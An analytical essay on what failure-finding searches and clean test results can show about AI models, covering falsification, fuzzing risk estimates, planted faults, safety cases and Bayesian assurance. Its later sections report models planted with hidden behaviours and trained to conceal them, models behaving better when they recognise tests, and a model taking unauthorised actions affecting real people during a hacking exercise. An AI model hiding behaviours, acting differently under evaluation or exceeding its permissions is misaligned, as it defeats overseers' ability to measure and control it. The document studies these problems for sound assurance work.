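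A search can get closer to failure than random sampling on most tests and still find fewer failures. This happened when Peltomäki and Porres tested WOGAN on AFC27, a requirement that a fuel controller must keep the mixture close to its target after a sudden change of throttle. WOGAN trains one network to generate a variety of dangerous inputs and another to reject those it predicts are safe. On a scale where zero means failure, three-quarters of WOGAN's tests scored 0.164 or lower, while three-quarters of the random tests scored 0.737 or lower. Yet WOGAN found a failure in significantly fewer runs than random sampling did.

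The cause was the analyzer, which was inaccurate for scores close to zero and so could not reliably tell failures from near misses. Without it, the generator found a failure in 96% of runs. On AFC27, OGAN succeeded in every run of up to 300 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in 42%. The competition reported no successes for random sampling on AFC27 in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. This is hard to believe, because about 93% of such runs should succeed at the rate Peltomäki and Porres measured.

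A tester looking for contradictions could make the same mistake by training a predictor mostly on small violations. If the predictor's scores don't separate a gap of 0.19 from one of 0.21, the tester may use up the budget on questions with gaps just below a threshold of 0.2. Using part of the budget for unfiltered questions would guard against this.

### When access to the internals helps

Peltomäki and Porres also provide results from the 2021 competition for zlscheck, a tool that can access the system's internals. All three methods in the table had up to 300 simulations per run, with 50 runs for each requirement. The figures are falsification rates.

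| Requirement | Random | OGAN | zlscheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel controller (AFC27) | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds if engine below 3,000 rpm | 16% | 100% | 10% |
| Speed below 65 for 20 seconds if engine below 3,000 rpm | 28% | 96% | 4% |
| A rule about gaps between cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnet, normal tolerance | 86% | 98% | 100% |
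| Magnet, wider tolerance | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| F-16 stays above the ground | 0% | 36% | 0% |

Access to the internals helped a lot with the magnet. With the wider tolerance, zlscheck needed 1.1 simulations on average to find a failure that random sampling never found. But zlscheck did worse than random sampling on the two gearbox rules with misleading scores. OGAN, which rescales its scores to prevent one quantity from hiding another, did far better than either method on those rules. Access to the internals may not help if the search is minimizing a misleading score. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because zlscheck can also adjust an input while a simulation is running.

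The results for the steam condenser are similar to those for the magnet. Yaghoubi and Fainekos used gradients and violated its pressure requirement in every run, but ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo never violated it in the 2025 competition. FReaK did in all ten runs of the free format, after an average of 45.1 simulations. It had no access to the condenser's internals, but it learned a model of the condenser and used it to calculate promising inputs instead of finding them by trial and error.

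Gradients should help even more when an input has many parts. The inputs that Peltomäki and Porres tested contained three to 40 numbers, so a black-box method could learn a lot by trying different values. A question to a language model can be changed in far more ways, so gradients could save many more calls, unless long reasoning makes the gradients unreliable.

### An experiment on contradictions

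Control systems can't show which method is best at finding contradictions in language models. A direct test would use one open model, so that every method could run on it, and one hard rule, such as the negation rule. Each question could come from a template with ten slots and 1,000 permitted words per slot, and ordinary code would write the negation. Random sampling, black-box search and gradient search would all choose from the same questions.

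Each run might have a budget of 10,000 model calls, including any that a method uses for training. A gradient would count as two extra calls. The researchers would tune all the methods on a different rule beforehand, then run each method 50 times. If one method succeeded in 50% of its runs and another in 80%, the difference would be more than three standard errors. With ten runs each, the same difference would be about one and a half standard errors.

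They should also vary how rare the failures are. A separate random sample of a million questions could be used to set three violation-score thresholds, exceeded by one question in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The main runs would continue after the first violation and record when each method reached each threshold. Random sampling should do well at the first threshold, where it needs about 200 calls on average. At the third, it would have only about a 5% chance of success in 10,000 calls, so that threshold would test whether the other methods can use the scores of ordinary questions to find the rare ones.

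The researchers could count separate faults by replacing the words in each violation one at a time to see which words it depends on. If 300 violations all disappear when "unless" is replaced, they probably have one cause.

Someone who needs to test a model now can start with a random sample of a few hundred questions. If the sample contains several violations, the tester has examples to study and an estimate of how common they are. If it contains none, the tester can still use the scores to start a directed search.

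## What can be inferred when a search finds no violations

A *clean search* is a directed search that uses its whole budget and finds no violation. Its tests are not a random sample, because a directed search uses earlier results to choose later tests. The rule of three, which puts an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n clean draws, assumes that the draws are independent, so applying it to a clean search can give a limit that is far too low.

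### Why the rule of three fails

Suppose a model contradicts itself on one input in 10,000, and inputs near those score no higher than any others. A random sample of 50,000 inputs then finds at least one contradiction with probability 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%.

A directed search also runs 50,000 tests, but it starts from 1,000 random inputs and tries 49 small variations on each. If small variations almost never move an input into or out of a failing region, the search is little more informative than 1,000 independent tests. Its chance of finding a failure is then about 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 10%.

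This search will therefore find no violations nine times out of ten. In those cases, a tester who applied the rule of three to all 50,000 tests would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.006%, when it is actually 0.01%.

The 1,000 starting inputs are still independent draws. If they came from the input distribution D, the rule of three applies to them and gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The other 49,000 tests can't lower that bound unless the tester knows something about how the failures are arranged. Fluri and colleagues tested 50,000 boards in their genetic search on chess but drew only about 3,000 of them at random. If they had found no violations, the upper bound on the failure rate for random boards would have been about 0.1%.

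A search that finds no failures can also be much stronger evidence than the same number of random tests. Suppose failures occur on one input in a million, but the score rises gradually toward them, so that the search reaches a failure from one start in 100. All 1,000 starts then miss with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, while 50,000 random draws miss 95% of the time. But a tester who has found no failures has none to study, so can't tell which of these two situations applies.

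### Dividing up the input space

Engineers who test control systems have tried to solve this problem by modelling the inputs that the search did not test. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, present an algorithm that estimates what share of the input space leads to failure, even if no test has failed. It uses the requirement score, which is negative when the system breaks the requirement, and works as follows:

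1. It spreads some tests over a region of the input space, then adds others where a low score looks most likely.
2. As in Bayesian optimization, it fits a Gaussian process to the scores in that region to predict the scores of untested inputs.
3. If the predictions are above zero throughout the region, even after allowing for their uncertainty, the algorithm labels the region safe. If they are all below zero, it labels the region failing. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and starts again on each half.
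4. It keeps running some tests in the labelled regions, and withdraws a label if new results cast doubt on it.

At the end, the algorithm adds up the volume of the input space where its models predict failure. This volume equals a failure rate only if all inputs are equally likely.

The group tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic system meant to stop it from hitting the ground. The search varied three starting angles, and the group repeated the test from different altitudes. Each Part-X run used up to 5,000 simulations, and the group compared the results with random samples of 250,000.

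| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Estimated failing inputs per million | Upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

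From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X's estimate closely matches the 679 per million from random sampling. From 2,338.5 feet, no run crashed, but Part-X still estimated that about three inputs in a million would cause a crash. That estimate is probably too high, which is a better error in a safety test than one that is too low. The aircraft's lowest point rose almost exactly foot for foot with the starting altitude, from 0.45 feet below ground level at 2,338.0 feet to 0.06 feet above it at 2,338.5 feet, which suggests that no input causes a crash from the higher altitude.

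The upper limit of 8.8 per million is about 70 times lower than the rule of three gives after 5,000 random tests with no violations. The improvement comes entirely from the statistical models. The limit reflects only how much the estimates varied between runs, so it doesn't account for errors common to every run.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove a separate bound on how much of a region the algorithm may have mislabelled. After n tests in a region, the mislabelled share is, with probability at least 1 − α, no more than

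(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n,

where P is a probability taken from the region's model. With 40 tests and α at 5%, this limit is at least 28%, even if P has its most favourable value of 1. The guarantee for the whole input space multiplies one term for each region, so with ten such regions it may hold with a probability of only 4%. The proof therefore gives much less assurance than the estimates in the table seem to offer.

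Part-X also assumes that the score changes smoothly within each region and that the tester already knows the settings that control how quickly the modeled score can change. In the example with 1,000 random starts, the score gives no sign of a failure, so Part-X would probably find only flat, safe scores and label the failing regions safe.

### Estimating the rate from one model

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a single Gaussian process to the whole input space. It needs only a pass or a failure from each test, and predicts the probability that an untested input will fail. In each round, the program chooses three new tests:

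- **Exploration:** an input where the model is very uncertain, with some preference for inputs that are common in use.
- **Boundary:** an input close to where the model's predictions change from passing to failing.
- **Failure region:** an input drawn from the region that the model expects to fail, with common inputs more likely to be drawn.

To estimate the failure rate, the program uses the model to predict whether the system would fail at each of about 250,000 points on a grid. It weights each point by how often it would occur in use, then adds up the weights of the points where the model predicts failure. These predictions take far fewer resources than running the real system.

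The group applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed 571 of 999 tests, and its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random tests would have found about six failures. Nobody knows the true rate, but the estimates were within 1% of the truth on three artificial problems with known answers. Moss and colleagues report that the method is supplementing the evidence for US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

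The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on exploration. On an artificial problem with two separate failing regions, the group tried different combinations of the rules with 90 tests each. The boundary rule alone gave an estimate with a 94% error, because without exploration it tends to concentrate on a single region. Using all three rules together gave an error of 3.6%.

This method is best suited to measuring a failure rate once a search has found some failures, and it is less useful when a search finds none. The model counts an input as a failure only if it predicts at least a 50% chance of one, so after 999 passes its estimated failure rate would probably be zero or close to it. For systems with random outputs, the group uses a different formula with a confidence interval. If every test passes, that formula gives a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, which is far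 too confident.

### Counting new discoveries

*Fuzzing* tests software by feeding it automatically generated inputs, often thousands a second. Fuzzing researchers have a way to judge a search that finds no bugs, and it doesn't require a smooth score. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares a tester to an ecologist recording species. Each input is like a catch, and each part of the program's code that the input reaches is like a species.

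The *Good–Turing estimator* uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next catch will be a new species. If 20 parts of the code have each been reached by only one of 1,000 inputs, the next input has about a 20/1,000, or 2%, chance of reaching something new. Because a new bug would count as something new, this is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches this method for campaigns that have found no vulnerability.

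The estimate is often much too high, because one input can reach many new parts of the code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long branch of a program. The number of parts seen once jumps to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one part no other input reached. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. In tests on four programs with real bugs, their estimates were still about 40 to 350 times the chance of finding a new bug, compared with about 125 to 3,600 times for the older estimates.

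Those tests drew every input from the same distribution. Many popular fuzzers are adaptive. They save any input that reaches new code, then try variations on it. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this raises the chance of finding a particular bug as the campaign continues. They call the resulting error in risk estimates *adaptive bias*. An estimator that ignores this bias makes the remaining risk look much too low, and an engineer who relies on that estimate might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

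Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections. The *Reset* estimator counts only the parts of the code seen once since the fuzzer last saved a new input. The *Mean Local* estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input, then averages them according to how often the fuzzer uses each one. Suppose the fuzzer uses input A 90% of the time and input B 10% of the time. If 1,000 variations on A have reached two parts of the code once each, and 50 variations on B have reached five, the estimate is

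0.9 × 2/1,000 + 0.1 × 5/50 = 1.2%.

Lee and Böhme compared these estimators in 24-hour adaptive campaigns on eight programs. Reset was at least 100 times too low for every program, and about 2,600 times too low on average. Mean Local was typically about 70 times too high, which their own correction reduced to about 33 times. Overestimating is the safer error, but an estimate that is dozens of times too high may never fall far enough to justify stopping.

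Even an accurate estimate describes only the search. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets it as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, finds a vulnerability that the tester missed. This is useful for security, but it isn't the probability that an ordinary user's next input will cause a failure.

### Which methods work for text?

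Part-X would be hard to apply to ordinary questions. Cutting a three-input space once along each dimension gives eight regions. With 20 inputs, it gives about a million, and testing each region 40 times would take about 42 million tests. A program can turn text into a list of numbers, but most points in that space don't correspond to any real question, so the failing volume would mean little. The method could still work for a narrow template. If a forecasting question varies only in its deadline and the number of votes a bill needs, the input space has two dimensions and the score may change fairly smoothly.

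The model that Moss and colleagues use has a similar problem, and they warn that their grid may not scale to more dimensions. With ten inputs, a grid of the same fineness would have about 10²⁷ points. For text, a tester could replace the grid with a log of real questions and predict the chance of a contradiction on each, but the estimate would depend on unchecked predictions. It would be safer to use the predictions only to choose questions, run the AI model on those, and weight the actual results, as in importance sampling.

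Good–Turing estimates are the easiest to apply to text because they don't require dimensions, volumes or smooth scores. They do require a list of species, and a language model runs much the same code for every question. The tester would therefore have to define species by something other than the code that runs, perhaps by subject or kind of reasoning.

How the tester defines a species could determine the estimate. If the tester sorts 1,000 questions into ten broad subjects, each subject will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If every question counts as its own species, the estimate will be 100%. Neither estimate is much evidence about contradictions, because a model could contradict itself on a familiar kind of question. For text, these estimates are more useful for deciding whether a search has stopped producing new kinds of question than for putting an upper bound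 on a failure rate.

### Planting failures to test the search

Planting contradictions for a search to find is a more direct way to learn what it misses. Someone who isn't running the search makes 20 copies of the model and trains a different contradiction into each. One copy might assign a 90% probability to both an event and its negation whenever a question mentions a certain stock exchange. The search then runs on every copy with its usual budget. Only finding the planted contradiction should count as a success, because the copies may also contain natural ones.

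If the search finds 18 of the 20 copies, its estimated detection probability is 90%, but with so few copies, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 72%.

The tester can use this number to interpret a clean search on the real model. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has a violation of the planted kind, and let d be the detection probability. After a clean search, the probability is

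π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

If π is 50% and d is 90%, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The table shows how much the result depends on π and d.

| Probability before the search | After a clean search, if d is 90% | After a clean search, if d is 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 22% |
| 90% | 47% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.6% |

The last row is the most realistic if the question is whether a large language model ever contradicts itself, because almost everyone would be nearly certain beforehand that it does. One search that finds no contradictions should hardly change their minds. It is more useful to ask a narrower question, such as whether the model has a fault that affects at least one question in 5,000. The planted faults should then also affect about one question in 5,000.

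Repeating the search may add much less evidence than it seems to. If each run had an independent 10% chance of missing a fault, five clean runs would divide the odds that a fault exists by 10⁵, or 100,000. But the search may miss the same two planted faults every time. If natural faults behave the same way, runs after the first add nothing, and the odds fall only tenfold. Running the search several times on each copy would show how independent the misses are.

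### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The calculation assumes that the search would detect natural failures about as often as planted ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a search has a single detection probability. The researchers used several training methods to implant hidden behaviours in 56 language models, and also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools.

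The agent's success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made models harder to audit. A search might therefore find 18 of 20 faults planted in one way but far fewer of those planted in another. Its success rate on natural faults could differ just as much from its rate on planted ones.

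AuditBench is difficult partly because its models were trained to conceal their hidden behaviours. Natural contradictions probably involve no concealment, which might make them easier to find. But they could also be harder to find, because planted faults often have a clear trigger and a large effect, while many natural contradictions may arise from small errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning. In Potash's tests of current models, for example, inconsistencies were largest when the models had to combine several uncertain claims.

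A tester can reduce this problem by planting several kinds of fault and reporting the results for each kind separately. If the search finds all ten faults that it can approach through gradually rising scores but only two of ten isolated ones, reporting only the combined rate of 60% would hide its weakness on isolated faults. The tester could also use natural failures, by collecting contradictions that random sampling found in an earlier, weaker version of the model, running the search on that version without revealing them, and counting how many it finds. This avoids artificial faults, although the contradictions that remain in the stronger model may be harder to find.

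Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the most effective tools used other models to generate diverse prompts for the model being tested. This fits the example of the search with 1,000 starts, which failed because it examined too few different places.

### When a clean result is evidence

Planted failures are an example of what Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur gives a general rule for weighing a clean result. Let q₁ be the chance that a search finds a violation in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A clean search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

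(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a search has a 90% chance of finding a violation in an unsafe model (q₁) and a 10% chance in an acceptable one (q₀), finding none divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so a 50% probability falls to 10%. If the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

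A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a clean result informative. Some searches are so thorough that they find a contradiction in almost any model, including models that contradict themselves too rarely to matter. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 40%. If both are 90%, a clean result doesn't change the probability.

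The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances of missing a violation, although Kaur describes it as depending on the gap between the two detection rates. Detection rates of 99% and 90% give chances of missing of 1% and 10%, so finding nothing lowers the odds tenfold. Rates of 60% and 51% have the same gap, but the chances of missing are 40% and 49%, so finding nothing lowers the odds by less than a fifth.

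Kaur's rule also explains why testers can't count every question in a directed search as a separate trial. An expert who asks 100 questions, each based on the previous answers, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur considers counting each question the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

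Most of Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but two of the comparisons are misleading. A caption says that the evidence from one campaign with rates of 90% and 10% differs by two orders of magnitude from the evidence from five campaigns with rates of 90% and 85%. The amounts are actually almost the same, lowering the odds by factors of 9 and 7.6. With five campaigns of each kind, the factors would be about 59,000 and 7.6.

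Kaur also states that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one with a single failure. Both results are evidence of safety, because the comparison is between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%. The first should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the second about 2.6 times, so a single failure fits the safer model better. It lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 7, compared with 14 for no failures.

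Both rates are hard to measure in practice. The tester can estimate q₁ by running the search on copies of the model with planted failures, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The search could then be less effective on the real model than on the copies, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula indicates. Estimating q₀ requires models that the tester already knows are acceptable. If none are available, the tester can use a cautious upper limit on q₀ to avoid overstating the evidence.

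### Pairing the search with a random sample

Random sampling gives a limit on the failure rate without assumptions about how failures are arranged, while directed search can find failures too rare for a sample to catch. A tester can get most of both benefits by dividing the tests between the two methods. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure under three ways of using 100,000 tests, for each of the two kinds of fault from the beginning of this section. Each directed search runs 50 tests from each random start.

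| Fault | All random | All directed | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects one input in 10,000, with no hint in the score | over 99.9% | 18% | 99.4% |
| Affects one input in a million, but the search reaches it from one start in 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Splitting the budget modestly loosens the upper bound on the failure rate. If all 50,000 random tests are clean, the bound is 0.006%, compared with 0.003% if the whole budget had gone to random sampling. In return, the tester has a good chance of finding the second kind of fault.

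The order of the work matters, because the results of the search must not influence the random sample:

1. The tester fixes the consistency rule, the threshold for a violation, the input distribution and both budgets in advance.
2. The tester draws the random sample from logs of real use, or from the best available substitute, and records every score. If the sample is clean, it gives a limit on the failure rate, and the scores can also support an extrapolation from near-failures.
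3. The directed search begins from varied questions, including the highest-scoring ones in the random sample. Using them doesn't affect the limit, because the tester drew the sample first.
4. The same search runs on copies with planted failures to estimate how often it misses each kind.

The tester should report the random sample and the directed search separately. If neither finds a violation, the report might read: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.006% of questions like those in the log produce a violation. A directed search of 50,000 further tests found none, and the same search found 18 of 20 planted faults." It would be a mistake to combine the two into 100,000 clean draws, because the directed tests were not drawn at random from the log.

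If the search does find a violation, the limit from the random sample still holds for the unrepaired model. Repairing the fault changes the model, so the tester needs a new random sample to set a limit for the repaired version. Reusing the old questions would be risky if the developer had seen them, because the repair might work on those questions and fail on others.

A violation in the random sample that the directed search misses also reveals a natural blind spot in the search, and the tester can model the next set of planted faults on it.

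## What a clean search can support in a safety case

A developer that wants to release a model must argue from its test results that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries call a written argument of this kind a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

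A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the model rarely contradicts itself in this use". Evidence might be the record of a test that found no violations. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. A developer would make the same mistake by writing "contradictions are rare" and simply attaching the log of a clean search, because the log shows only that one search, run in one way, found nothing.

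### A fragment for advice that nobody can check

Suppose a ministry asks a model how likely each of the country's flood defences is to fail in the next 30 years, and repairs those with the highest estimates. The model makes 200,000 assessments a year, and nobody will know for decades whether they were right. But a tester can check that the model's probabilities of failure and survival add up to one, and that it rates a defence at least as likely to fail within 30 years as within 10.

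The developer claims that contradictions occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, where one use is an assessment and the related questions the rules require. That rate allows up to two contradictions a year on average. The table lists what must be true for the ministry to rely on a clean directed search.

| What must hold | What the clean search contributes | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
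| The rules cover the errors that matter | Nothing | Comparisons with real floods, and a list of harmful errors from flood engineers |
| The tested inputs match real use | Nothing, because the search picks inputs for their scores | A random sample of the ministry's own assessments |
| The search would have found violations | A reason to doubt that they exist, as strong as the search's detection rate | Planted failures, and natural ones from earlier versions |
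| The model has not changed since | Nothing | Version records, and a new sample after each change |

The claim about contradictions could be true even if the rules missed every error that matters. Suppose the model puts the risk for old earth embankments at a tenth of its true value. For an embankment with a 20% chance of failing within 30 years, it answers 2%. It also gives a 98% chance that the embankment survives those 30 years and a 1% chance that it fails within the first ten. These answers satisfy every rule, but the ministry repairs the wrong defences. No search for contradictions can find this error, however large its budget. The ministry could find it by asking for one-year forecasts, adding them up across all its defences, and comparing the total with the number that fail that year.

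Consistency is some evidence of accuracy, since Potash found larger errors in answers that conflicted with others. That evidence weakens if the developer trains the model on the contradictions a search finds, because the model may learn to avoid contradictions without becoming more accurate. Cotra (2026) has a similar worry about alignment benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the benchmarks.

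A change to the standing instructions counts as a change to the model, because it can reduce violations of one rule but increase violations of others, as Fluri and colleagues found with GPT-4.

The ministry can also rely less on the claim by asking the related questions every time it uses the model. This requires extra calls, but ordinary code can then stop any contradictory assessment before anyone acts on it. Each clean use also adds evidence for the claim. After 18 months, the ministry would have about 300,000 clean uses, enough to support the claim at 95% confidence if the uses are independent and later use is similar.

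### Confidence in the whole argument

*Assurance 2.0* is a method for building safety cases and judging how much to trust them. Its users look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why an argument might fail. They then refute each one or change the system or the case. One defeater for the flood model might be that the search used only questions about rivers, while a third of the ministry's defences are on the coast.

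*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the claim that an AI system would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The paper distinguishes a probability stated in a claim from confidence that the claim is true. For example, "fewer than 1 in 100,000" is part of the developer's claim about the flood model. A reviewer who is 95% confident in that claim is judging the argument and evidence for it.

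The part of the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues analysed had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This multiplication assumes that the doubts are independent, but adding them gives nearly the same answer without that assumption, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%.

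The developer would need to be 98.7% confident in each of the four conditions in the table. If it is 99% confident in three of them but only 80% confident that the search would have found violations, overall confidence falls to 78%. More work on the other three could raise it to 80% at most.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% for components that depend on judgements about the future. To make such judgements reproducible, they used language models in place of the experts in a *Delphi* process, a structured way to collect estimates from a panel. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may all overlook the same defeater.

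They also suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could help. For the flood model, a clean random sample of about 300,000 assessments would support the claimed rate without the directed search, so the 80% would no longer limit the case. This is a strong reason to take the random sample whenever the developer has the resources.

### Adding clean tests to prior confidence

A developer usually has some reason to trust a model before the final tests, such as the record of earlier versions. Bayesian methods can use this, but they normally require a complete prior, which few people could defend. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method uses whichever prior consistent with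 that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

The simplest version in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) starts from an assessor's confidence that a robot will never fail catastrophically. Hardly anyone would believe that a language model never contradicts itself, so the flood example needs a weaker starting point. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the contradiction rate is no more than ε, which is 1 in a million. The developer claims that the rate is no more than b, which is 1 in 100,000.

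The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. A model just above b breaks the claim but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After n clean random draws, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If θ is 80% and n is 100,000, the two terms are 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724 and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. The confidence is then 0.724/0.798, or 91%.

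| Confidence before testing (θ) | After 100,000 clean draws | After 300,000 clean draws | Clean draws needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 62% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 94% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 91% | 98% | 173,000 |

A clean directed search can raise θ before the random draws begin. Suppose the search has a 90% chance of finding a violation in a model that breaks the claim, and a 10% chance in one that meets the stricter limit of 1 in a million. By Kaur's rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. An assessor who began at 50% would move to 90% and then need about 83,000 clean random draws instead of 327,000.

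That saving depends on the 90% holding for every model that breaks the claim, including one whose violation scores give no hint of where its failures are. If the model fails on 1 input in 100,000 and its failures are isolated, a search of 100,000 tests that runs 50 from each random start has about a 2% chance of finding one. A clean result is then very weak evidence, and the assessor still needs about 325,000 random draws. To claim the larger saving, the developer needs evidence that the model's failures are not isolated. The developer could take contradictions that random sampling found in earlier versions and check how often small changes to those questions produced smaller contradictions.

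The formula also assumes independent draws from a stable pattern of use, but the model's errors on neighbouring defences may well be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to correlated failures by adding an unknown probability that one failure follows another.

How much detail the developer records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the logs show that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. A log for the flood model should likewise separate contradictions that could hide a weak defence from those that could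 only lead to money being wasted on a sound one.

Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier work on staged deployment, in which a limited release produces the evidence for a wider one. The ministry could start with defences that protect farmland. But if the questions about towns differ from those about farmland, clean results from farmland would support only a weak claim about towns.

The probability of a year without a contradiction may be more useful to the ministry than a failure rate. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contradicting itself in each use, the chance of no contradictions in a year of 200,000 uses is only 14%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that a system will run for some future period without failing.

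### Models that recognise tests

These calculations all assume that the model behaves the same in testing as in use. A model that recognises a test might reason more carefully than usual. Suppose the flood model contradicts itself in 1 of 50,000 real uses, but recognises 80% of test questions as tests and never contradicts itself on those. A sample of 300,000 test questions would then contain 1.2 contradictions on average instead of six, and the chance of it containing none would rise from 0.25% to 30%.

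Current models recognise many tests. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. These audits put the model in invented situations, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would recognise a plain forecasting question as a test.

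Testers who see better behaviour may be unable to explain it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or because they recognised the test.

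Models recognizing that they are being tested is probably a bigger problem for directed search than for random sampling, because an assessment from the ministry's log looks like any other, while a question mutated 20 times may look very strange. Asking the related questions in separate conversations also makes the test harder to recognize, since a question followed immediately by its negation looks like a consistency test.

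### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues partly from searches that found little. It says that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The report gives four grounds: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The assessment resembles a clean search because its value depends on whether it would have exposed severe misalignment if there had been any.

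In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

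In terms of Kaur's rule, METR doubted that a dangerous model would have produced very different results from a safe one. If so, the results are weak evidence about which kind of model Anthropic has. An argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem, but it stops holding as models improve, even if every later alignment assessment finds just as little.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

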